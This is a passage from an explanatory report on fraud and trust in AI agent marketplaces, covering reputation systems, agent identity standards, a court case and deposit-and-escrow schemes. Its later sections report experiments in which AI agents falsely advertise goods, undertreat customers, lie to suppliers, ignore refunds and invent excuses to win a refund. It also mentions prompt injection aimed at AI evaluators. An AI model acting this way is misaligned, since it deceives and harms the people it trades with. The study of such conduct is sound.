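Anduin measures popularity, and the test measured how well it predicts popularity. A correct prediction shows only that the buyer paid the seller. With x402, buyers commit to paying before they see the goods, so a payment from a cheated buyer raises the seller's rating as much as one from a satisfied buyer. Repeat purchases would be better evidence of quality, but they are rare on x402.

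Some of the choices in the test may not have been real, because Anduin's dataset still includes payments between different wallets of the same owner. If an owner moves all its wallets from one of its shops to the next, a method based on shared customers will predict the move very well.

The method does not help newcomers. A buyer with no past payments has no connections from which to calculate a rating, and a new seller has no rating until someone who shares a supplier with the buyer buys from it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of approved sellers. A single payment is then enough to produce some ratings.

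Anduin also does not stop a seller that earns its customers honestly and then cheats them. The proof covers only ratings built from fake buyers, and assumes that any payment from an honest buyer reflects real service. It also assumes that the fraudster owns none of the sellers the buyer already uses. Suppose the fraudster owned the shipping service and had honestly sold the importer $4 of data. Its fake buyers could then pay the shipping service and get the money back. Under summation or amplified flow, each fake buyer could add $4 to the rating of the fraudster's next shop for the price of two fees. Maximum flow would still limit that rating to $4.

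Ramji and colleagues developed Anduin at Circle, which would benefit if agents made more payments in its stablecoin. Nobody else seems to have tested Anduin yet.

### Limiting the sum at risk

AgentValve, designed by Zhang and colleagues, also follows paths of trust from the buyer, but uses them to limit how much the buyer can pay. It builds on Bazaar, a 2011 system for online marketplaces that is unrelated to the x402 catalogue of the same name.

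Each participant in AgentValve trusts certain others up to a fixed amount. Suppose the importer trusts the roaster up to $10, and the roaster trusts a seller of bicycle parts up to $10. The importer can then pay that seller up to $10. While a $10 payment is unresolved, AgentValve reserves the trust on both links, so no other payment can rely on it. If the importer reports that the purchase went well, that trust becomes available again and the importer gains a direct $10 link to the seller. If the importer reports a problem, the reserved trust disappears from both links. If there is no report by a deadline, the trust becomes available again and nothing else changes.

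Fake identities don't increase the amount at risk. If honest participants trust a fraudster through two links of $10 each, they can't have more than $20 at risk with the fraudster at any moment. The fraudster can create thousands of identities that trust one another without limit, but every payment still has to pass through one of the two $10 links. In simulations with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed at the limit. Two simpler rules, one that added up positive reports and one that added up the value of reported sales, allowed 10,000 times as much.

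A new seller can buy its first link from one of a few participants that the system trusts from the start. It pays a nonrefundable fee equal to the trust it receives, so a fraudster that pays $10 to join and immediately steals $10 only breaks even. Honest newcomers pay the same fee but can earn it back over many sales.

Dishonest buyers could try to destroy trust between honest participants by complaining about good purchases. AgentValve limits this too, because buyers must first pay honest sellers to gain the links needed for such an attack. If paths can have at most six links, the damage can't exceed five times what the dishonest buyers have paid.

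These protections make AgentValve expensive and restrictive. Approving a common payment on Ethereum costs about 4 to 21 cents, which is reasonable when buying a bicycle but far more than the one cent paid for a coffee price. The system also refuses honest purchases when the buyer and seller aren't connected strongly enough. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments. The loosest settings they report let only half the payments through, and 44 were impossible under any settings. Nearly all payments went through in a denser simulated network, so AgentValve would work worst in a young market, where buyers know the fewest sellers.

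The limit applies to the amount at risk at one time, not to total losses. A seller that delivers honestly for months gains more trust with each good report, and can then steal a larger sum. Buyers who don't notice a fraud can also lose money repeatedly. If the importer doesn't realise that a coffee price is stale, it doesn't complain, and once the deadline passes the seller can use the same trust to sell it another stale price.

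## Identifying who answers for an agent

Fake reviews and replaced names work because buyers can't tell who owns an account. If they could, a cheated buyer would have someone to sue, and a market could ban the owner as well as the account. But an agent's "identity" can mean several things. A shop that receives an agent's order for a $200 bicycle might ask four questions:

- Which software sent this request?
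- Which company runs that software?
- Which principal does the agent act for?
- What has the principal allowed it to do?

Which agent placed an order, whom it was acting for and what that person authorized are separate questions, and answering one often leaves the others open. The order might really come from Meta's Muse, for instance, but be placed for a thief using someone else's account, or for a person who only asked for a price comparison.

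Websites have long relied on two weak clues to answer the first question. One is the user agent, a line of text in which a program gives its name. Any program can write any name there, so fraudsters can make their requests appear to come from ChatGPT's browsing tool. The other clue is the internet address a request comes from. Many agents run on rented cloud servers, so the address may point to the cloud company instead of the customer renting the server.

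### A signed web request

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that replaces these clues with a digital signature. Engineers at Google and Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, wrote the current draft. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the scheme, which uses a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures, and the public key lets anyone check them but not make new ones. A request goes through five steps.

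1. The company that runs the agent creates the two keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
2. Before the agent contacts a shop, its software signs a short text. The text includes the shop's web address, the address of the public key, a label for the key, and the times at which the signature starts and stops being valid.
3. The agent sends its request with the signature and these details attached.
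4. The shop's server fetches the public key, or uses a copy it has saved. It checks that the signature matches and hasn't expired.
5. The shop decides what to do with the request.

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the text. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone has authorised the request. If the address belongs to a well-known company, the shop can reasonably conclude that the company runs the agent. If the address is unfamiliar, the shop learns only that it is dealing with the same party as last time. If a hidden instruction on a web page has tricked the agent, its next request will still carry a valid signature.

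The signature may also cover less than a shop expects. At minimum, it covers the shop's address but not the page or the contents of the order. Anyone who copies such a signature can reuse it for other requests to that shop until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. A dishonest intermediary could change an order from one bicycle to ten without invalidating the signature. An agent can prevent this by also signing a fingerprint of the order, but the draft doesn't require it.

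If a thief steals the private key, all the company can do is remove the matching public key from its website. Shops that have saved a copy will keep accepting the thief's signatures until they refresh it. In the draft's example, they may keep a copy for a day.

Web Bot Auth makes impersonation much harder, but it does little to stop an operator from returning under a new identity. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an operator can drop one address and set up another, and they don't try to prevent it. Anyone who owns a domain name can create any number of subdomains for free and use each as a separate identity. The scheme is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

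### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Payment companies have added a register of approved agents to this scheme. Visa and Cloudflare announced the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, and Cloudflare (2025) said it was also working with Mastercard and American Express. According to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, a developer registers its agent with Visa, which keeps the agent's public key in its directory. Each signed request carries a single-use number and a label that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.

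Cloudflare can check the agent's request on the shop's behalf. It confirms that the request has a signature, fetches the key from the directory, and checks the time, that nobody has recently used the same one-time number, and that the label is valid. It then reconstructs the text that the agent should have signed and tests the signature against it. In Lohe and Allen's example, the signature covers the page as well as the site and lasts for an hour. The one-time number prevents a thief from reusing a copied signature within that hour.

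The register helps identify which company runs the agent, and a developer that Visa removes can't return just by setting up a new web address. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the protocol also has signatures for recognising the consumer and for payment. But the "paying" label only indicates what the agent intends to do. The agent needs something more specific, such as a mandate, to show that the cardholder wanted this bicycle at this price.

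Both schemes identify buying agents to shops, but shoppers' agents also need to know who runs the shop, especially when they pay before delivery. The basic kind of certificate behind the padlock in a web browser proves only that whoever runs the site controls its web address, so someone who sets up a fake shoe shop can get one too.

### Credentials from the principal

A shop cannot learn what a particular customer has authorised from a web address or a place in Visa's directory. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that would let an outsider verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people give an app access to their calendar or sign in to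 one site with an account from another.

The coffee importer's credential might state that the agent may buy commodity prices for up to fifty cents each until six o'clock. It would also identify the agent and carry a signature linked to the importer's account. South and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who someone is, from authorisation, which establishes what they may do. They add auditability, meaning that everyone involved can later check that nobody has altered the records.

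An honest seller who saw this limit would refuse to sell the importer's agent a $5 report, but a dishonest one would take the money, so the importer still needs a wallet or bank that enforces the limit. For flights, South and colleagues suggest that a booking service could store the card and enforce it.

The credentials can let each agent verify the other. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital's agent sends a claim to an insurer's agent. If neither can verify the other, an impostor could submit false claims in the hospital's name, and the insurer might reject genuine ones out of caution. A buying agent and a selling agent could also exchange credentials before any money moves.

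Alan Chan, one of South's co-authors, and other colleagues proposed in 2024 that each running instance of an AI system should have its own identifier, linked to whoever is accountable for it. A product name is too broad for this. If one Muse user repeatedly returns damaged bicycles, a shop that can recognise only "Muse" must either put up with the fraud or turn away every Muse user. An instance identifier would let the shop block that user's agent and complain to the right person.

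### Cancelled permissions and sub-agents

A principal must be able to cancel a credential when someone steals it or the agent starts to misbehave. The simplest way is to make credentials expire quickly. Suppose a stolen credential allows purchases of $20 and the thief makes one a minute. The thief can spend $28,800 if the credential lasts a day, but only $200 if it lasts ten minutes. Sellers can instead check a list of cancelled credentials before each sale. Cancellation then takes effect faster, but purchases may fail when the list is unavailable, and whoever keeps the list may learn where the agent shops.

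An agent can also delegate work to other agents, which makes the checks harder. Suppose the importer gives its agent $100 to spend, and the agent delegates to five sub-agents. A seller must be able to trace each sub-agent's authority back to the importer, and no sub-agent should have wider permissions than the agent that delegated to it. Even if each sub-agent stays within a $100 limit, the five could together spend $500 unless they share a running total.

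*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that keeps a running total of spending. Before a transaction, it reserves the amount against both the limit for one purchase and the overall limit, then issues a single-use credential. It also checks each time that the authority is still current. If that check covers the whole chain of delegation, cancelling the first agent's authority also stops its sub-agents.

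Web Bot Auth doesn't provide this kind of chain. A request can carry signatures from two parties, and one party can sign over the other's signature. But Meunier and Major warn that this shows only that the other signature was present, not that its signer delegated anything.

### Making an identity costly to replace

Even a genuine credential may do little to deter fraud. The theory of cheap pseudonyms implies that a ban matters only if the cheat can't easily get another name, and some identities are much harder to replace than others.

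| Who can get the identity | What a banned cheat needs to return | What others learn |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a web address | Another address | The address |
| A verified business | Another company and its documents | The company's name |
| The operator of a registered agent | Whatever the registry requires for a new entry | Whatever the registry publishes |
| Each person, once | Someone else's credential | Possibly only that the holder is a distinct person |

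Checking businesses is the most familiar method. Banks already verify their customers, and Ayers, whose company, Socure, is developing equivalent checks for agents, calls them "Know Your Agent" in *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*. Suppose it costs $300 to set up a company and pass the checks. A seller that charges $200 each for bicycles it never delivers recovers the $300 by its second victim, so the cost of a new company is a weak deterrent. The stronger deterrent is that victims and the police know where to start looking.

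At $300, the same check is excessive for cheap goods, since half of the sellers with any income in the main x402 catalogue had each earned less than $4 in total. A market could instead require verification only from sellers who want to take larger payments.

Governments could also require people to register their agents, as they require companies to register. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and co-authors have argued for public registration. A company register gives anyone with a complaint a name and an address, and an agent register could do the same. But the registrar must check who is responsible for each agent. Anyone can register an agent under ERC-8004 without such a check.

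A register can help honest operators even if no one checks its entries. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a standard file in which an operator describes its agent's identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. This helps a website decide how to treat the agent, but the website has to rely on the operator's own description.

### Proving that someone is a distinct person

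Proof of personhood shows that a real person stands behind an account and that this person has no other account in the same market. An issuer first checks, perhaps with a passport or a face or iris scan, that the applicant is a person who hasn't already received a credential. The applicant's device then keeps a secret number that the issuer has certified. To join a market, the device calculates

name = *H*(secret number, market)

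where *H* is a hash function, the kind of one-way calculation used in Hashcash. The same person always gets the same name in one market and a different name in every other. A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof lets the device show that it used a certified secret without revealing the secret or the owner's real name.

If the market bans that name, its owner can't return with the same credential. Two markets also can't match their customers by comparing names. The method serves the same purpose as Friedman and Resnick's envelope with carbon paper, but the owner doesn't need to go back to the issuer for each market.

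South and colleagues suggest combining such credentials with delegation, so that an agent can show it represents a verified person. If all of one person's agents have to present the same credential, the market can count them as one participant, which would prevent one owner with 500 wallets from posing as 500 reviewers.

Proof of personhood suits reviewers, who mainly need to be distinct, better than it suits a seller who takes $200 in advance. It doesn't show that the person is honest or give a cheated buyer anyone to sue. A buyer that pays for coffee price data through x402 may not need to identify itself at all, because the seller can confirm payment before delivering. Requiring everyone in a market to meet the same identification standard would mean collecting a lot of personal information for little benefit.

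### Privacy, exclusion and rented identities

The most obvious objection to identifying agents is surveillance. If an agent presented the same identifier everywhere, shops could combine their records of what its owner reads, compares and buys. Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to an individual for this reason, and suggest that the key should represent a company or a role. Using a different name in each market reduces the problem further. These methods give more protection to someone buying information, such as the price of coffee, than to someone buying a bicycle, who has to provide a delivery address.

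Small developers and people who run open-source agents on their own computers may also lose access. Anyone who can publish a key at a web address can use Web Bot Auth without asking permission. Its draft states that a missing signature is not evidence against a visitor, but shops can still treat it that way. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would admit all agents registered with Visa or Mastercard, even on sites that block most other automated traffic. If many shops choose such a setting, most of them will block agents that lack a card network's approval, even well-behaved ones.

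That would give the issuers of credentials considerable power, because a refusal or a mistake by one company could shut a developer out of much of the market. Published criteria, a right of appeal and competing issuers would help, but competition weakens the guarantee that each person has only one identity. If a market accepts credentials from five issuers that don't compare their records, a cheat can return four times after the first ban. The issuers could prevent this by comparing records, but that would reduce privacy somewhat.

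The hardest problem to solve may be that people can sell or rent their credentials, much as Amazon's fake reviewers put their own accounts at sellers' service. A cheat will choose the cheapest way to return, so the real cost of re-entry is

min(cost of a new identity, cost of renting one)

If a $300 business check produces accounts that rent for $30, the check adds only $30 to the cost of starting again with a new account. The market can raise the rental price by penalizing owners who rent out their accounts, since someone who risks losing access to a useful market for years will want more than $30. But penalties do little to deter people who never planned to use the market, and harsh ones also hurt owners whose accounts were stolen. Storing an account's credentials on a device that won't export them makes theft harder, but it doesn't stop an owner from being paid to approve a stranger's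 requests.

### Standards in late 2026

No single standard covers all four questions. Meunier and Major's text is a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the web's technical rules. The draft dates from September 2026 and expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces it. It deliberately leaves out whom an agent acts for and what the agent may do.

Other bodies are working on those questions. In February 2026 the American standards agency NIST asked for comments on a project to apply existing identity and authorisation standards to agents. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has begun work on agents' credentials and payments. All these standards are voluntary, so they don't require agents to identify themselves or shops to accept agents that do.

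### Amazon v. Perplexity

An American lawsuit has come closest to testing those questions. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and of refusing to stop when asked. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

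An earlier case seemed to favour Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke an outside company's access even if users had shared their passwords with that company (Jones Day, 2026). In March 2026 a district court accepted Amazon's argument and issued an injunction against Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit soon paused the injunction and overturned it on 4 August.

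The decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The user's own browser then contacts Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users of agents liable to prosecution.

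Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Part of that evidence was that the assistant might not choose the best product or price. Experiments with buying agents show that this risk is real, but it falls mainly on the shopper.

The ruling concerns only an early stage of the case and the two hacking laws. Cooley points out that the result might differ for an agent whose developer's servers contact the shop directly. Many agents do this, because they run in the cloud and keep working while the user's computer is off. The judges also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September.

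Amazon then turned to its terms of service, filing an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. It objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see users' passwords or payment methods. Amazon says shopping agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision about whether to deal with them.

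Once an agent identifies itself, a shop can block it with a single rule, so an operator that expects a refusal has a reason to keep its agent anonymous. Shops may also refuse agents for reasons unrelated to fraud. Amazon told reporters that agents bypass the personalised features of its pages, where it also sells advertising. Requiring agents to identify themselves would be easier to defend if shops had to explain why they refused one, but the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether either obligation exists.

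The contract approach could also shift the risk to shoppers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling in McCarthy's article, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if they are the ones accessing Amazon. If websites enforce bans on agents through their terms, people could be legally liable for sending an agent to a site whose terms they haven't read. Goldman accepts that websites need some power to keep out hostile visitors, but expects them to claim more than they need.

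## Deposits, escrow and checks on what was delivered

Knowing who runs an agent helps a buyer who has been cheated. Deposits and escrow can protect a buyer who never learns the seller's name, because the seller doesn't control the money at stake. How much protection a market needs depends partly on whether selling agents cheat without being told to.

### The TruthMarketTwin experiment

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online market called TruthMarketTwin. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, controlled all ten buyers and ten sellers. The researchers ran each condition five times, with ten rounds per run. In every round, sellers decided what to make and how to advertise it. The market fixed the prices, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying.

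| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | $4 | $2 |
| Price | $8 | $3 |
| Value to the buyer | $12 | $4 |

An honest sale of a high-quality product earned the seller $4 and gained the buyer $4. A seller that advertised a low-quality product as high quality earned $6, and the buyer lost $4. Buyers rated each purchase, and the ratings appeared after a delay. From a set round onward, sellers could erase their record by re-entering the market.

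The instructions told sellers to maximise their profit and mentioned that they could advertise any quality, regardless of what they had made, but did not tell them to cheat.

In each round the researchers also asked every seller about hypothetical situations, and kept these interviews out of the agents' memory. Asked about a final round, after which the market would delete all reputations, every seller chose to switch to low quality every time. Asked about having many bad reviews for fraud, sellers favoured a new identity in 63% of answers. Asked about the start, when buyers knew nothing about them, they chose to sell low quality in 43% of answers.

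These answers are weak evidence of what sellers would do. Each question offered two options, and the dishonest one often mentioned higher profit, which was the sellers' assigned goal. The question about re-entry also stated that the sellers had already committed fraud.

But the sellers did advertise low-quality goods as high quality, in 26% of the products they listed. They also re-entered the market 10.6 times per run, about once per seller. In the runs that Lei and colleagues used to test deposits, the share of falsely advertised products without deposits was 13%, so this share varies considerably.

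Cheating was still far below the most profitable level. With its production budget of $18 a round, a seller could have made nine low-quality products, sold them all as high quality and earned $54. If every seller had done so, each run would have had 900 false sales, but the runs without deposits averaged 45.8. Buyers could afford everything on sale and bought it all, so bad ratings never reduced a seller's sales. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether ratings deter cheating.

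### What deposits changed

In the other version of the market, sellers could attach a truth warrant to a product, which was a deposit they lost if a particular claim was false. The deposit for a claim of high quality was $8. A buyer who received low quality could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
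| Misdescribed sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Honest high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Deposits left both buyers and sellers better off, mainly because sellers made more high-quality products. With ratings alone, sellers wrote a lot in their reasoning about repairing trust after bad reviews, and their plans to deceive increased sharply in the last three rounds. With deposits, they wrote more about quality and truthful advertising, and plans to deceive did not increase in those rounds.

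The sellers who still cheated don't seem to have lost any deposits, since their 14 false sales earned $84, the full $6 each. Either these products carried no deposit or no buyer challenged them. The improvement therefore seems to have come from sellers responding to the rules, without any penalties being imposed.

The researchers then repeated the test with bad news for the sellers, who could now also exchange messages.

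| Message to sellers | False sales, ratings only | False sales, with deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Platform fees have risen | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors have cut prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Deposits lost most of their effect in the price war, but the size of this loss is uncertain because there were only five runs and their results varied widely. The price war existed only in the message, and sellers were apparently responding to its wording. The market still fixed all prices, and an honest high-quality sale still earned $4, which doesn't fit Lei and colleagues' suggestion that a price war makes honesty less profitable. Pressure didn't raise cheating in general, since even without deposits, sellers under pressure made far fewer false sales than sellers in the runs without bad news.

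### Cheating by newer models

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tests more cleanly whether sellers cheat without being told to, because some of its sellers were given no goal. The sellers ran on GPT-5.1 and acted as experts offering a service like car repair. Four experts competed for four customers, who were equally likely to have a large or a small problem. One treatment cost the expert $6 and solved either problem, and the other cost $2 and solved only the small one. A customer gained $10 if the treatment worked, and had to pay even if it didn't.

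In markets that lasted one round and had no rules against fraud, expert agents that were given no goal always planned to use the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, and customers stayed away. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers took part, but the fraud continued. When customers couldn't recognise individual experts, the agents gave the cheap treatment for 99.8% of large problems, compared with 73% for people in a 2011 experiment with nearly the same design. When customers could recognise experts, the figures were 87% for the agents and 64% for people.

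One sentence in the instructions could almost eliminate undertreatment. Experts told to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer undertreated about 2% of large problems when customers couldn't recognise them. But an agent's owner writes its instructions, and the customer can't read them.

More recent models cheat in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulations, where the goal is to make money. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

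Claude Opus 5 also refunded customers only $8.54 across six runs in which it competed with other models, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money by ignoring refund requests because there was no clear penalty. This means *F* was close to zero in the fraud profit condition.

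An agent can do well in these simulations without being dishonest. GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it had the highest average balance, $15,515, on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the version without competitors.

There is little evidence from real businesses. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent that was given an iPhone app with 61 users and told to grow the business as much as possible in 24 hours. The company reports that the agent lied, sent spam and earned no new revenue. This was a single run, but it involved real people and money.

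### When a deposit makes cheating unprofitable

The numbers in TruthMarketTwin show how large a deposit needs to be. Let *q* be the chance that a false claim leads to a successful challenge. A seller that cheats with an $8 deposit at stake earns 6 − 8*q* dollars on average, and an honest one earns $4. Honesty is therefore more profitable when

6 − 8*q* < 4, or *q* > ¼

Honesty is more profitable than cheating only if *q*, the share of false claims that buyers successfully challenge, exceeds the seller's savings from cheating divided by the deposit. In this example, cheating saves the seller $2 in production costs, so a $16 deposit would work if buyers successfully challenged more than one false claim in eight. A $2 deposit would not work even if buyers caught every cheat.

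Buyers also have to find it worthwhile to challenge. A challenge costs $1 and wins $8 if the claim was false. If *m* is the probability that the claim was false, the buyer should challenge when

8*m* − 1 > 0, or *m* > ⅛

Buyers in TruthMarketTwin saw the true quality after each purchase, so they knew whether a challenge would succeed. The coffee importer might only suspect that a price is stale. If buyers who can't see quality for themselves believe that all sellers are honest, none will spend $1 on a challenge, and cheating becomes profitable again. With the figures above, the market settles only when sellers cheat on one sale in eight and buyers challenge one in four.

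With an $80 deposit, sellers would cheat on one sale in 80 and buyers would challenge one in 40. A larger deposit reduces both fraud and challenges, as long as the verdicts are correct.

### Why an honest seller can afford the deposit

An honest seller expects to get its deposit back. Suppose the market holds the $8 for a week, and the seller could otherwise earn 10% a year on it. The delay costs the seller about 1.5 cents. Losing the deposit to a mistaken verdict on one sale in 100 adds an average of 8 cents per sale, so its profit falls from $4 to about $3.90. A cheat that buyers catch half the time loses an average of $4 per sale, so its profit falls from $6 to $2.

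A seller's willingness to post the deposit is therefore evidence of honesty, much as a long guarantee suggests that a manufacturer expects its product to last. Lei and colleagues show that deposits can produce a stable market in which buyers accept claims of high quality only when a deposit backs them, and challenge every false one. Buyers can accept goods advertised as low quality without a deposit, because those can't be worse than described. A seller that makes a false claim either loses its deposit or fails to attract a buyer.

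Deposits work only if buyers refuse claims made without them. In the simulation, buyers bought everything, so a seller could cheat without posting a deposit and keep the full $6. A buying agent's owner could enforce the refusal with ordinary software that filters out offers without deposits before they reach the AI model.

### Escrow with an evaluator

A seller who has put down a deposit can lose it after a bad sale, whereas escrow holds back the payment until someone has accepted the work. ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, is a standard for escrow on Ethereum. Gatta and colleagues describe three roles in it: a client, a provider and an evaluator. If the coffee importer orders a $40 report on the Brazilian harvest, the importer is the client, the seller is the provider, and the evaluator decides whether to accept the report.

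1. The importer's agent, the client, pays $40 into escrow.
2. The selling agent, the provider, writes the report and submits it.
3. The evaluator checks the report and decides whether the provider gets the $40 or the client gets a refund.

With escrow, the provider knows before it starts that the client has the money, and the client knows that the provider can't take it and disappear. The basic x402 payment doesn't give the client this protection, but ERC-8183 was designed to work with x402.

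Escrow makes fraud less likely to succeed, but a cheat whose work fails the check loses only what it spent producing the work. If an agent can write a worthless report for 5 cents and sell it for $40, it makes money as long as the evaluator accepts more than one in 800. Escrow therefore works best when combined with a deposit that the provider loses if the evaluator rejects the report. A $10 deposit raises the break-even acceptance rate to about one in five.

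### Bribed and mistaken evaluators

An evaluator that decides who gets the money is an obvious target for bribes. Suppose it earns $1 per job and, like the patient sellers in earlier examples, values a dollar from the next job at 90 cents today. Its future work is then worth $9 today. A provider with a worthless $40 report could offer it $10 to approve the report, and the evaluator would gain by accepting even if it were certain to lose all future work. If the chance of discovery were only one in two, any bribe above $4.50 would be enough. Unless it has a deposit of its own to lose, this evaluator is suitable for $4 jobs but not for $40 ones.

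Clients have a reason to bribe evaluators too, because a client who gets a refund may still be able to use the report. With three evaluators and a majority vote, a cheat has to bribe two of them, but honest clients and providers then pay three fees. The vote gives no protection if one owner runs all three under different names, so evaluators need identities that are hard to duplicate.

An honest evaluator can still be wrong. If three evaluators each independently misjudge one report in ten, the majority will be wrong about 2.8% of the time. If all three run on the same AI model, they may make the same mistake, and the vote will hardly help. The report could also contain a prompt injection designed to make the evaluator approve it.

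### Quality that nobody can check

For some work, even a careful evaluator can't tell whether the client got what it needed. An evaluator can confirm that a mechanic replaced a part without knowing whether the old part was broken. Erlei and Meub tested this kind of limited check by letting customers see which treatment they had received. Experts could no longer charge for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one, but experts given no goal still gave the cheap one for nearly all large problems.

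In a market where customers couldn't recognise individual experts, this check reduced the share of possible gains that agents achieved from 47% to 9%. In the experiment with people, it raised that share from 13% to 34%, so a rule that has worked for people may fail for agents.

Prices could have removed the expert's incentive to choose the wrong treatment. An expert that charges $3 for a treatment that costs it $2, and $7 for one that costs it $6, earns $1 either way. But GPT-5.1 customers looked mainly for low prices and didn't consider which treatment the prices encouraged.

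Requiring experts to solve the customer's problem worked better, and all customers took part. Experts still overcharged, but this only moved money from customers to experts. The simulation enforced the requirement perfectly, whereas a real market would need someone to establish whether the problem was solved. That may be easier than judging the treatment, since a driver, for example, can usually tell whether the car starts.

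Sometimes it takes months before anyone can properly judge what was delivered. A forecast of the Brazilian harvest, for example, can't be properly judged until the harvest is in. The market could hold the provider's deposit until then, but a deposit held that long costs the provider much more.

### False complaints by buyers

A buyer can cheat as well, by complaining about work that was fine. This is particularly tempting with information, which the buyer can keep.

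A market that gives buyers a strong reason to report fraud needs accurate verdicts, because a false complaint that is upheld pays as much as a true one. In TruthMarketTwin, a challenge costs $1 and a successful one wins $8, so if the evaluator upheld more than one false complaint in eight, buyers could profit by challenging every honest sale. Reducing the prize to $2 would raise that threshold to one in two, but buyers with real doubts would then challenge only if they thought their chance of winning was better than even.

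Buying agents may make false statements even when their principals don't ask them to. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes a test in which six agents tried to get a £350 refund for a cancelled train. The user had missed the claims deadline by a week. She told the agents to try everything possible and then became unavailable. Simulated companies and officials answered the agents' messages.

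Claude Fable 5.1 found an email about the user's mother being ill and falsely gave her illness as the reason for the late claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash told the bank that the user was abroad, and later that she was in a remote area without a phone signal, to explain why she couldn't complete identity checks. All six agents asked the bank for a chargeback, but it approved none.

The agents' persistence varied widely. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, while Claude Opus 5.5 sent eight in twelve weeks. An evaluator who must read every message from an agent like Grok could spend more on a dispute than the purchase was worth. A small charge for each complaint, refunded if the complaint succeeds, would discourage excessive messages without costing an honest buyer much.

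### Money tied up and fees

Deposits can be hard on sellers with little money. In TruthMarketTwin, $18 is enough to make four high-quality products and one low-quality one, which earn $17 if the seller is honest. But if the $8 deposits have to come out of the same $18, each high-quality product ties up $12. The seller can then make only one of them and three low-quality products, for a profit of $7. It would earn more, $9, by making nine low-quality products and describing them honestly. A deposit meant to encourage quality could push poor but honest sellers into lower-quality goods.

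Fees are the main obstacle to checking small purchases. Ramji and colleagues point out that evaluators' fees and minimums of about $1 are far larger than the typical x402 payment of one cent. If a buyer will spend at most 5% of the price on checking, a $1 fee makes sense only for purchases of $20 or more.

### Sampling, repeating the work and cryptographic proof

There are cheaper ways to check work than asking an evaluator to judge each delivery.

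| Method | What it can establish | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Whether a seller cheats regularly | A full check on a few sales | A single large fraud |
| Repeating the work | Whether a second attempt gives the same result | About as much as the original work | Work with more than one good answer |
| Cryptographic proof | That a particular program produced the result from particular data | A lot of computing by the seller | False data and physical goods |

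Sampling makes checks affordable for cheap goods. In the earlier coffee example, a seller saves 6 cents per sale by supplying a stale price. Suppose the market spends $1 to check one sale in 1,000, chosen at random. This adds only a tenth of a cent to the cost of each sale. By the same rule as before, the deposit must exceed the saving divided by the chance of a check:

$0.06 ÷ 0.001 = $60

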